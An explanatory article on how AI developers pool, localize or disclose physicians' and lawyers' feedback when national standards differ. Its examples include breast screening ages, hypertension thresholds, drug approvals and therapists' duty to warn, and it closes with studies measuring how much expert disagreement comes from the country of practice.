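# Aggregating expert feedback when professional standards differ between countries

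## What is expert feedback, and why does it matter where the experts practice?

Expert feedback is the judgment of qualified professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, on answers that an AI model has written. AI developers buy these judgments in bulk and use them to train and test models. The professionals follow the rules of the place where they practice, and clinical guidelines, approved drugs and laws differ between countries. Two experts in different countries can therefore give the same answer opposite grades without either making a mistake.

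A 42-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether she should book a mammogram, and it tells her to book one now and have another every two years. An American doctor gives this answer a high grade because the main national recommendation in the United States starts routine screening at 40. A British doctor marks it down because the National Health Service sends its first invitations at about 50, and a healthy 42-year-old would ordinarily have nothing to book. Each doctor is right about their own country, but the woman didn't say which country she lives in.

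A *jurisdiction* is a country, or a part of one, with its own laws, regulators or official professional standards. A *professional standard* is what guidelines, regulators, courts or custom in that jurisdiction require of a competent practitioner. The split between the two doctors is a *jurisdictional disagreement*, meaning that it disappears once the question states the jurisdiction. If the woman had written that she lives in Leeds, the American doctor could have looked up the British program and would have marked the answer down too. A disagreement about whether the answer was too blunt would remain even with that information.

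Collecting such judgments is now an industry. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI developers, supplies tens of thousands of part-time experts to customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). In its *Healthcare Expert* listing for international physicians, Mercor tells applicants that their standards "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". Another Mercor advertisement, which survives as a copy on a job board, offered generalist physicians $150 an hour to score diagnoses and care recommendations. Applicants had to be in the US, the UK or Canada, so the two doctors who disagree about the mammogram could both have worked on that contract.

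### Comparing two answers

In the simplest form of expert feedback, an expert reads a question and two answers, usually both from the model in training, and marks the better one. The form may offer a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers commonly reduce this rating to a choice between the two answers before training. They record one answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected".

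No expert can read every answer the model will write during training, so the developer first trains a second model to predict the experts' choices. This is the *reward model*. It takes in the text of a question and an answer, and puts out a single number $r$, the answer's score. The usual recipe ties scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{expert prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

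The predicted chance that the expert prefers answer A is 50% if both answers have equal scores, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions. Training adjusts the reward model to make the experts' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the expert's choice. It is about 0.31 if the chosen answer was one point ahead and 1.31 if it was one point behind.

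In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them without further input from the doctors, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the chatbot to give more of the kinds of answers that score well.

In the standard setup, the reward model receives a question and two answers but nothing about the expert who compared them. The doctor's country is therefore *hidden context*, a fact that shaped a rater's judgment but that the data do not record. Lambert warns that low accuracy across raters may mask differences in context, which a reward model can average over without resolving. He also points out that a chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative. This makes it even harder to work out afterwards what the expert had in mind.

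### Rubrics

A *rubric* keeps more of the expert's reasoning. The expert lists criteria for one question and assigns points to each, positive for what a good answer contains and negative for errors. For the mammogram question, the two doctors might write the following, with points invented for illustration.

| Criterion | American doctor | British doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tells her she is due for a routine mammogram now | +8 | −6 |
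| Tells her routine screening starts at about 50 | −6 | +8 |
| Asks about symptoms and family history | +5 | +5 |
| Explains the risk of a false alarm | +3 | +3 |

The score of an answer is the points of the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum positive points:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Both doctors' positive points add up to 16. Suppose the first answer tells the woman to book now and asks about her family history and symptoms. It gets 13/16, or 0.81, from the American rubric and −1/16, or −0.06, from the British one. A second answer tells her that screening starts at about 50, asks the same questions and explains false alarms. It gets 0.13 from the American rubric and a perfect 1.00 from the British one. (A single answer can score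 below zero. Developers average over all the questions in a test and then clip the model's overall score to lie between 0 and 1.)

A person could check the answers, but when there are thousands of long ones, developers use another language model as an *automated grader*. A script gives the grader the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and the grader returns "met" or "not met". The script repeats this for every criterion and calculates a score from the points. The grader applies each criterion without checking whether it is appropriate. Under the American rubric, it will correctly report that the second answer puts the starting age at 50, and the script will subtract six points without anyone checking whether the woman lives in America.

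Unlike comparisons, rubrics sometimes reveal the influence of an expert's country. Anyone who reads the two columns can see that the doctors disagree only about an age limit.

### HealthBench

The best-known collection of rubrics in medicine is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares it with a Chinese benchmark of its own. The physicians come from 26 specialties and 60 countries, with an average of only a little over four physicians per country.

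According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, language models wrote most of the conversations from physicians' specifications. OpenAI then filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and self-consistency, and the physicians wrote a rubric for each one. Every conversation ends with a user message that the model under test has to answer. Each rubric criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and it agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

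A smaller set, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 conversations and 34 fixed criteria that several physicians validated. These cover critical behavior such as sending a user to emergency care. Criteria that general probably apply across countries. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) point out in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation, that many of the conversation-specific criteria do not, because they assume the institutions, medications and care pathways of one region. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), which examined how well HealthBench fits Japanese care, gives the example of a criterion that might require an American or Russian hotline number for a user with suicidal thoughts. A model that gave a Japanese user the right Japanese number would lose those points.

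A hotline number in a grading criterion shows which country it comes from, but an age limit or a first-choice drug often doesn't. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark that builds its rubrics from published guidelines, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without formally linking them to guidelines or medical evidence. Within one country, the missing link mainly raises concerns about rigor. Across countries, it also means that a reader surprised by a criterion cannot look up whose guideline it is based on.

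The same physicians also influence a consumer product. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as the result of two years' work with more than 260 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries and who gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* gives a later figure of more than 700,000 responses. Many of these physicians had also worked on HealthBench, a company spokesperson told Becker's for *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*.

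Rubrics can also be used directly in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write 16 answers to each question. A second model marked each answer using the rubric, and the marks served as the reward. In one experiment, they used about 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and held back 1,000 for testing. The model trained on the physicians' own rubrics scored 34.8%, against 23.9% for one whose grader gave a mark from 1 to 10 without any rubric. The physicians' criteria are therefore quite a strong training signal, and that signal includes whatever a physician assumed about the user's country when writing a criterion.

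### Law and finance

Lawyers meet the problem sooner, since few legal questions can be answered without knowing the jurisdiction. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, modeled a rubric test for law and finance on HealthBench. The test, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria collected from 182 professionals. The lawyers held an American law degree or a foreign equivalent. The questions span 114 countries and dependencies, and the American ones cover 47 states and territories.

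Those counts come from an automatic classification of the questions' text and do not show where the 182 experts practice. A question about Kenyan land law may have come from a Kenyan lawyer or from a London lawyer with a Kenyan client. The average is also under ten questions per country or dependency, which is enough to test whether a model's answers take the jurisdiction into account, but too few to measure how accurate they are on any one country's law.

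Akyürek and colleagues encouraged the experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction when they wrote a question, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. This removed some of the disagreement in advance. Their definition of legal accuracy begins with identifying the applicable law and jurisdiction, so a model that recites the wrong country's statute perfectly should still lose points. Separate experts later reviewed the criteria and judged 93.9% of them to be justified. This is a good result, but the questions often indicated their jurisdiction, and a user who types one line into a chatbot may not mention it.

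### What the developer has to decide

Graders often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a split in 22.5% of cases in HealthBench's grading data, where a median of two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. A split can come from a grader's mistake or a vague criterion as easily as from a difference between national standards. The raw data show one "met" and one "not met" in each case, so the developer first has to find the cause. Correcting a grader makes sense if the grader made a mistake, but if both doctors are right by their own countries' standards, a correction replaces one country's standard with another's.

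Some conflicts never reach the developer. If only the American doctor writes the rubric for the mammogram question, no second doctor objects, and one country's standard enters the data as if it applied everywhere.

Even if the developer notices the difference and establishes that both doctors are right, it still has to decide what to put in the training set. It can pool the judgments, localize the answer or disclose the difference.

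*Pooling* means combining all the experts' judgments into one score or ranking. A developer can average the scores, take a majority vote, or put everyone's comparisons into one file and train a single reward model on it. For the mammogram question, averaging the two rubrics gives the first answer 0.38 and the second 0.56. The criteria about age cancel out, and the second answer wins only because it explains false alarms. A majority vote would favor the standard of whichever country had supplied more doctors. Both methods apply the same ranking to every user, wherever she lives.

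To *localize* is to give or reward the answer that is right in the user's jurisdiction. Each country's verdict then counts for users in that country. The developer has to know which jurisdiction each expert's judgment reflects, and the model needs information about the user's jurisdiction. Hisada and colleagues localized 79 consultations from the HealthBench test for Japan. A language model drafted the changes, and Japanese physicians chose among the drafts and revised them. For example, where an original criterion gave 191 or 192 as the emergency number, the Japanese version gives 119.

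To *disclose* is to tell the user that standards differ between jurisdictions and how they differ. The chatbot would tell the woman that routine screening starts at 40 under the main American recommendation and at about 50 in the British program, and that what she should do next depends on which health system she uses. Ordinary rubrics can reward this. Akyürek and colleagues have a category for handling uncertainty, under which a legal answer earns points for follow-up questions or for alternative scenarios that show how the law applies to different facts. The user's country could be one of those facts. Only asking "Which country are you in?" doesn't disclose the difference, but it gives the model the fact it needs to localize.

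## How far do clinical guidelines, drug approvals and laws differ between countries?

A developer loses more by ignoring which countries the experts come from if professional standards often differ between those countries. Medical authorities in rich countries agree on most of the treatment of common diseases and differ mainly over thresholds, starting ages and cost. Legislatures and courts have less reason to agree, because no shared body of evidence determines what the law is.

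### Blood pressure

A blood pressure reading gives the pressure, in millimeters of mercury, while the heart contracts (systolic) and between beats (diastolic). The risk of heart attack and stroke rises gradually with both. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the National Health Service in England, acknowledges in an evidence review that there is "no natural cut-off point" at which hypertension, or high blood pressure, begins. Guideline committees therefore have to choose a cut-off, and their choices differ.

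The 2025 American guideline, summarized in the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, defines hypertension as blood pressure of 130/80 or higher. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) kept the older threshold of 140/90 but created a category of "elevated" pressure below it. NICE and the Japanese Society of Hypertension also use 140/90. A healthy 50-year-old man whose readings average 134/84, and whose ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke is low, would therefore have hypertension under the American guideline but not under the other three.

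| | US (2025) | ESC (2024) | NICE (2019, reviewed 2026) | Japan (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypertension starts at | 130/80 | 140/90 | 140/90 | 140/90 |
| The man at 134/84 | Has stage 1 hypertension. Changes his habits for 3 to 6 months, then takes a drug if still at 130/80 or above | Has "elevated" pressure. Changes his habits, no drug | Doesn't have hypertension. Gets advice on healthy living | Doesn't have hypertension, but needs some follow-up |
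| Usual target of treatment | Below 130/80 | Systolic 120–129, if tolerated | Below 140/90 (below 150/90 over age 80) | Below 130/80 |

A model that tells this man he has hypertension is right in the United States but wrong in Britain and Japan. About 46% of American adults have hypertension if it starts at 130/80, and about 32% if it starts at 140/90, according to *The 2025 AHA/ACC hypertension guidelines*, an article on what the American guideline means for people with diabetes.

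The guidelines differ less in the treatment they recommend than in how they label blood pressure. *Targets for treatment and optimal strategies for managing hypertension in 2025* (Van den Born, Bejan-Angoulvant and colleagues, 2025) compares the American and ESC guidelines with those of the European Society of Hypertension and the International Society of Hypertension. Both the American and ESC guidelines would recommend a drug for the man at 134/84 if he had diabetes, chronic kidney disease or a history of heart disease. Without those conditions, he would qualify at a ten-year risk of 7.5% under the American guideline and 10% under the ESC's. (The two percentages come from different calculators, and the American one also counts heart failure, so the gap isn't exactly 2.5 points.) In all these cases, the American guideline recommends starting the drug at once, while the ESC's recommends it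 only if three months of healthier habits haven't brought his pressure below 130/80. At a confirmed 140/90 or more, all four guidelines generally recommend drugs whatever the patient's overall risk, and they start with the same classes of drug.

NICE is more cautious even there. For adults under 60 with readings between 140/90 and 159/99 and a low ten-year risk, it asks doctors only to consider a drug, according to *Hypertension in adults*, a summary of the 2019 guideline by Boffa, Constanti and colleagues. The summary also explains why NICE didn't lower its target after SPRINT, a large American trial that compared a systolic target of 120 with one of 140. In the patients closest to those NICE was considering, the lower target reduced deaths and cardiovascular events but increased acute kidney injury and abnormally low blood pressure. The investigators stopped the trial early, which left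 the long-term harms unclear. They also measured blood pressure with an automatic device after a period of rest, so a reading of 120 in the trial would have been higher at a normal British appointment.

Five years later, the ESC adopted a target of 120–129, citing newer trials. NICE's *Update information* lists no new evidence review of targets for people without cardiovascular disease since 2019. Some of the difference between the two targets may therefore reflect when the evidence was reviewed. Without being careless, an expert who grades an answer by the current NICE guideline can be using older evidence than one who follows the ESC.

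Evidence had less influence on the choice of threshold in Japan. In the radio talk *高血圧管理・治療ガイドライン 2025*, Ohya (大屋, 2025), who chaired the committee that wrote the Japanese guideline, says that people with readings of 130–140 over 80–90 have about twice as much cardiovascular disease as people at 120/80. The committee nevertheless kept the limit at 140/90, because health check-ups and insurance use that number and changing it without a social consensus would cause confusion, but it lowered the treatment target to below 130/80 for everyone. A Japanese doctor and an American doctor could therefore agree on every risk estimate and still disagree on whether the man at 134/84 has a disease.

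Limited resources can also keep a country from lowering its threshold. *Highlights of the 2018 Chinese hypertension guidelines* argues that a limit of 130/80 would create a huge burden in a country where many people with hypertension don't know they have it or receive no treatment. Van den Born and colleagues report that where drugs are scarce, the International Society of Hypertension's guideline advises immediate treatment from 160/100 and lifestyle changes first for low-risk patients between 140/90 and 159/99.

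Recording the country where a grader practices doesn't always show which guideline they used. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) recommends starting treatment for a fit 82-year-old at a blood pressure of 140/90, while the European Society of Hypertension generally recommends waiting until the systolic pressure reaches 160. Two doctors in the same Italian hospital could therefore use different thresholds. NICE also states that its recommendations are not mandatory, so a London cardiologist who prefers the ESC's target for a particular patient isn't necessarily making a mistake.

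### Breast cancer screening

England and the United States screen women for breast cancer on different schedules. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Breast Cancer* (2024) recommends a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74 for women at average risk. In England, according to the NHS's *Who breast screening is for*, a woman gets her first invitation between 50 and 53 and another every three years until her 71st birthday. A woman who follows the American schedule has 18 mammograms, compared with six or seven for a woman who accepts every English invitation.

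The Task Force found no randomized trial designed to compare starting ages, so it commissioned six teams to model them. The teams estimated the following results for 1,000 women screened every two years until age 74.

| | Start at 40 | Start at 50 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mammograms | 16,116 | 11,208 | 4,908 |
| Breast cancer deaths averted | 8.2 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| False alarms | 1,376 | 873 | 503 |
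| Overdiagnosed cancers | 14 | 12 | 2 |

(The difference in deaths is 1.3, not 1.5, because it is the median of the six models' individual differences.) An overdiagnosed cancer is one that would never have troubled the woman without screening. By these estimates, each additional death averted by starting at 40 comes with about 390 more false alarms and 3,800 more mammograms. The estimates are for American women screened every two years, so the numbers for the English program would be somewhat different.

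The Task Force judged this a good trade, and its rules exclude the cost of a service from the assessment. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises British ministers, has to consider cost. According to the government's *Breast screening programme overview* (2025), it ensures that screening does more good than harm "at a reasonable cost to the NHS". Two committees could therefore accept every number in the table and still choose different starting ages.

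The Task Force used to be closer to the British position. Until 2024, it recommended routine screening from 50 and left women in their forties to decide individually with their doctors. An American physician writing a rubric in 2023 could therefore have penalized an answer that the same physician would reward today. The date of a judgment is also hidden context, but it is easier to recover than the expert's country.

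Research could settle part of the disagreement. A large English trial called AgeX has offered some women an extra mammogram between the ages of 47 and 49, and others one between 71 and 73. The University of Oxford plans the first mortality report for 2027–28 and the final one for 2032–33. There is little direct evidence on how often to screen. The Task Force cites a Finnish trial in which women in their forties had similar mortality whether they were invited every year or every three years, but the trial had only 14,765 participants.

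The American recommendation also has legal force, because the Task Force's grades determine which preventive services most insurers must cover without charging the patient (AcademyHealth, *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*, 2026). Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy adds eight new members* (2026) reported that the panel's membership changed that September. In November, the Task Force held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025 and took up drafts on cervical cancer, alcohol and perinatal depression. If it revises the breast screening age, both the medical advice given to a 42-year-old American and the answer about what she has to pay could become wrong.

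### Drug approvals

A drug that is routine in one country may be unavailable in another, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) usually agree on whether to approve new drugs. In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016*, Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues (2020) examined 107 applications to the two agencies and found that they agreed on approval in 91% to 98% of cases. When the agencies differed on approval or permitted use, it was mainly because they drew different conclusions about efficacy from the same data or because the company had sent them different data.

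The comparison overstates how alike the two markets are because it covers only new drugs that companies submitted to both agencies. It leaves out old drugs, drugs that a company chose to sell in only one market, and decisions about who pays.

Metamizole, also called dipyrone, is an old drug for pain and fever. In rare cases it causes agranulocytosis, a severe drop in certain white blood cells that can make an ordinary infection fatal. The FDA withdrew its approval in 1977, and the drug is not licensed in the United Kingdom. In Germany it is among the most widely prescribed painkillers, and in Spain it is sold under the brand name Nolotil.

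Estimates of how often metamizole causes agranulocytosis vary widely. The International Agranulocytosis and Aplastic Anemia Study, which collected cases in several countries in the 1980s, put the excess risk at about 1.1 cases per million people for a week's use. Hedenmalm and Spigset (2002) used Swedish reports and estimated about one case per 1,439 prescriptions. If a prescription lasts a week, the Swedish figure is roughly 600 times higher. Doctors also have to compare metamizole with its alternatives. Ibuprofen and similar drugs can cause stomach bleeding and kidney damage, and opioids can cause addiction.

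The EMA reviewed metamizole again in 2024 at Finland's request. It concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks and strengthened the warnings so that patients would stop taking the drug and get medical help at the first signs of agranulocytosis, such as fever or a sore throat. An American doctor and a German one could therefore disagree about an answer recommending metamizole after surgery, as the two doctors did about the mammogram.

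In 2018, Spain's medicines agency advised doctors against prescribing metamizole to people they could not monitor, including visitors. The agency had received reports of agranulocytosis in British patients, though it could not establish whether British patients were at higher risk. A model advising a British tourist with back pain in Alicante would need context showing both that she is in Spain and that she is only visiting.

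Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic assessed lecanemab, a new drug for early Alzheimer's disease, largely from the same trial. In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues (2023) gave 1,795 people either the drug or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale where higher scores mean worse dementia, scores rose by 1.21 points with the drug and 1.66 with the placebo, so the drug slowed decline by 0.45 points, or 27%. Brain scans showed swelling in 12.6% of treated patients and 1.7% of those on placebo. Most cases caused no symptoms, but swelling and bleeding in the brain can be serious and occasionally fatal.

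The FDA gave the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 and full approval that July. A year later, the EMA's expert committee recommended refusing it because its effect on cognitive decline didn't outweigh the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. After the manufacturer, Eisai, asked for a re-examination, the committee recommended approval in November 2024 for a narrower group. This group left out patients with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, who have the highest risk of swelling and bleeding. The European Commission authorized the drug on those terms in April 2025. The American label warns about these patients but doesn't exclude them.

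The British regulator had approved lecanemab in August 2024, also excluding patients with two copies of ApoE4. On the same day, NICE published draft guidance against paying for it on the NHS, and its final draft of June 2025 reached the same conclusion. NICE judged the benefit too small to justify the cost of the drug, fortnightly infusions and repeated scans. Under these decisions, an eligible patient in England could legally receive the drug but would have to pay for it privately.

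Lecanemab's approval status is therefore almost the same in all three places, but patients' access to it differs. A patient with two copies of ApoE4 may qualify in Boston but not in Berlin. For a patient in Manchester with one copy, access depends on whether the NHS pays.

### Therapists' and lawyers' duties

A patient tells his psychotherapist that he is going to kill his former girlfriend. Does the therapist have to warn her?

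California's duty to act arose from a killing in 1969. A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him only briefly, nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Under a later statute, therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

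Not all other American states followed. In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), the Supreme Court of Texas refused to create a duty to warn. It cited a state law that allows therapists to tell medical staff or the police about a probable imminent injury, but doesn't authorize them to tell the person under threat.

England has no general duty of this kind, but the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, allows a psychiatrist to break confidentiality in the public interest when silence would expose others to a risk of death or serious harm. In *W v Egdell* (1990), the Court of Appeal sided with a psychiatrist who, against a dangerous patient's wishes, had sent a report on him to his hospital.

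German law makes it a crime for therapists to reveal patients' secrets without authority. Section 138 of the criminal code also makes it a crime for anyone to learn of a credible murder plan in time to prevent it and not notify the authorities or the person in danger. Therapists are exempt from reporting some other planned offenses if they seriously try to prevent them, but this exemption doesn't cover murder. If a patient threatens only to beat his former girlfriend, section 138 doesn't apply, but the therapist may disclose the threat if doing so meets the conditions of the general defense of necessity.

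| | Duty to act on a threat to kill? | May tell the police? | May tell the woman? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Texas | No duty to warn | Yes, if injury is probable and imminent | Not authorized by the statute |
| England | No general duty | Yes, in the public interest | Yes, in the public interest |
| Germany | Yes, if the plan is credible | Yes | Yes |

In all four places, a therapist who believes that a killing is imminent may call the police, so a model could safely tell her this before knowing the jurisdiction. The laws differ on whether the therapist *must* act and whether she may contact the woman directly. Because they differ even between California and Texas, "United States" would not be a precise enough label for this question.

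Lawyers' duties can conflict even more directly. Suppose a lawyer handling a house purchase suspects that the client's money comes from crime. An English solicitor must generally report the suspicion to the authorities under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, unless the information came in privileged circumstances, such as a request for legal advice. Telling the client about the report can be a crime. American lawyers have no general duty to report suspicious clients. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted with changes, require a lawyer to keep the client's information confidential unless an exception applies, for example to prevent serious financial harm from a fraud that used the lawyer's services. Advice to report the suspicion without telling the client would therefore be sound for the solicitor, but an American lawyer who followed it could face disciplinary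 proceedings.

### Why standards diverge

The breast screening figures make it possible to separate the shared part of a clinical recommendation from the local part. Let $v$ be the number of false alarms that a committee would accept to avert one death, and let $c$ be the cost of one mammogram, expressed in the same unit. Leaving aside overdiagnosis, the committee should start screening at 40 if

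$$1.3\,v > 503 + 4908\,c$$

The numbers 1.3, 503 and 4,908 are estimates that researchers anywhere can check and improve. The values of $v$ and $c$ are choices. Take a committee that ignores cost, so that $c = 0$, and accepts 500 false alarms per death averted. The left side is 650 and the right side 503, so it starts at 40. A committee that accepts only 300 gets 390 on the left and stays at 50. If the first committee began to count cost and treated 20 mammograms as being as bad as one false alarm, the right side would rise to about 748, and it too would stay at 50. (All these values of $v$ and $c$ are invented.)

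Differences between national standards have at least five causes, and new evidence would remove only some of them.

| Cause | Example | Would better evidence remove the difference? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different readings of the evidence | How far to lower blood pressure after SPRINT; how often metamizole causes agranulocytosis | Often, once every committee has reviewed it |
| Different disease rates | Japan screens for stomach cancer, which is much rarer in the US | No. Each policy can be right for its own population |
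| Different resources | Treating from 160/100 where drugs are scarce | No, but more money or lower prices could |
| Different values | False alarms against deaths averted; a patient's privacy against another person's safety | No |
| Different legislation and institutions | The Japanese insurance system's use of 140/90; the duty to warn | No. Somebody has to change the rules |

Countries' standards usually differ for several reasons at once. NICE's decision on lecanemab, for example, reflected a judgment that the benefit was small, a fixed budget, and a view of what else the NHS could buy with the money. Knowing that two experts disagree because of their countries is therefore not enough to tell whether one country might eventually adopt the other's view.

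Clinical experts in different countries can still check much of each other's work. Ohya says that lowering blood pressure by 10 points reduces cardiovascular disease by about 20%. A cardiologist in Texas can compare that claim with the trials without knowing about Japanese insurance. She would need to know the Japanese rules only to judge whether the answer applies the right threshold.

Legal rules don't split in this way. A legislature may well consider the factual question of whether warnings prevent killings when it writes a law, but a therapist's duty doesn't depend on the answer. "A therapist must warn the person under threat" is neither true nor false until someone names the jurisdiction, and the same is true of "a contract binds a minor." A Texan lawyer who has never studied German law can't grade an answer about section 138 from general legal knowledge. He has to look up the rule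 or leave the grading to a German colleague.

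## How much expert disagreement comes from the country of practice?

Nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement in the feedback developers buy comes from differences in national standards. A detailed analysis of disagreement in HealthBench doesn't test whether country has an effect. Experiments in which doctors in several countries assessed the same patient suggest that the effect is large for some decisions and close to zero for others.

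### What divides the physicians in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas, who reported the 22.5% rate of disagreement in HealthBench, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. To find out what drives the grades, the study models each judgment $y$ (1 for "met", 0 for "not met") as a sum:

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + b_{\text{criterion}} + \varepsilon$$

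Here $\mu$ is the average grade, about 0.76. The term $a$ is how much more lenient the physician is than average, $b$ is how much easier the criterion is than average, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. The model divides up the variance of the grades, which measures how much they differ.

| Source | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
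| Everything else about the case | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

A variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.066, so a typical physician's pass rate is only about 7 percentage points from the average. Differences in strictness between physicians therefore explain little of the variation. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 points.

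A physician's country could matter more than the 2.4% suggests, because a national standard makes a doctor stricter about some answers and more lenient about others. Suppose an American and a British doctor each grade 100 answers about mammograms, half of which say to start at age 40 and half at age 50. Each doctor passes half the answers, so they are equally lenient, but they disagree about all 100. The model would put this disagreement in the 81.8%.

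The 81.8% also includes inconsistency in how the same physician would grade the same case on different occasions. No physician in HealthBench graded a case twice, so the amount can't be estimated from the study's data. HealthBench cites research in which pathologists who reviewed borderline breast biopsies a second time agreed with their own first diagnosis in only 53% of cases.

Medical specialty and the subject of the conversation each explained almost none of the disagreement. Missing information explained somewhat more. Physicians had separately tagged the conversations in 8,526 cases by the kind of uncertainty involved.

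| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with a split | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the share of cases with a split divided by the share without one, or about 0.15 in the first row and 0.39 in the last. The odds ratio of 2.55 compares the two. Physicians agreed about as often on questions that medicine can't settle as on those it can, and they disagreed more when they didn't know enough about the user. But the tags account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

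An unstated country could well be this kind of missing context. To adapt HealthBench for Japan, Hisada and colleagues had to change drug doses, vaccination schedules, laboratory reference ranges and the stages of high blood pressure. But the tags don't show which fact was missing, and it may have been the user's age or how long a fever had lasted. Nobody has shown that it was the country. The analysis also compares different conversations rather than the same conversation with and without the missing fact.

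HealthBench's released physician judgments are unlikely to show how much disagreement comes from the country of practice. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians are identified only by anonymous numbers, and their description of the data mentions no country. They had to infer even a physician's specialty from the cases that person graded. The judgments also cover only HealthBench's general criteria, which are less tied to one country than the conversation-specific ones, so they would probably understate disagreement between countries even if OpenAI added each physician's country.

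### The same patient in three countries

Medical researchers have come closer to measuring the effect of country. In *Country differences in the diagnosis and management of coronary heart disease* (2008), von dem Knesebeck, Bönte and colleagues showed filmed consultations to 384 primary care doctors, 128 each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Actors following the same script played patients with chest pressure and other signs of heart disease. The doctors then reported what they would do.

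| The doctor would | US | UK | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consider coronary heart disease | 95% | 88% | 74% |
| Order a test for it | 89% | 80% | 39% |
| Prescribe a heart drug before any test results | 67% | 48% | 17% |
| Give advice about diet | 55% | 53% | 51% |

From these percentages one can work out how often two randomly chosen doctors would disagree. If a share $p$ of one country's doctors would prescribe the drug, two of them disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 44% for two Americans and 28% for two Germans. If the share in the other country is $q$, a cross-country pair disagrees with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, which is 61% for an American and a German. The gap between the cross-country rate and the average of the two same-country rates simplifies to a square:

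$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} = (p-q)^2$$

For Americans and Germans, the gap is 25 points on both the drug and the test, and almost zero on diet. For Americans and Britons, it is only 4 points on the drug, although their prescribing rates are 19 points apart. Moderate differences between countries therefore add little to disagreement rates. Rosendahl, Vanaveski and colleagues (2025) gave four written cases to 427 doctors in seven countries for *General practitioners' clinical decision-making in patients that could have cancer*. Nordic doctors would have ordered a key test or referred the patient at once about 20 percentage points less often than Baltic doctors. By the formula, that difference adds about 4 points to disagreement.

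Some of these gaps may have little to do with professional standards. The German doctors in the heart study had 5.5 minutes for a routine consultation and wanted to see the patient again in about six days, compared with 18 minutes and about eleven days in the United States. A doctor who would postpone the prescription to the next visit might still approve of a chatbot's answer recommending the drug. The data are also more than twenty years old, and newer comparisons are hard to find. *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, a review of such experiments, found 14 conducted in the United States and only three covering several countries.

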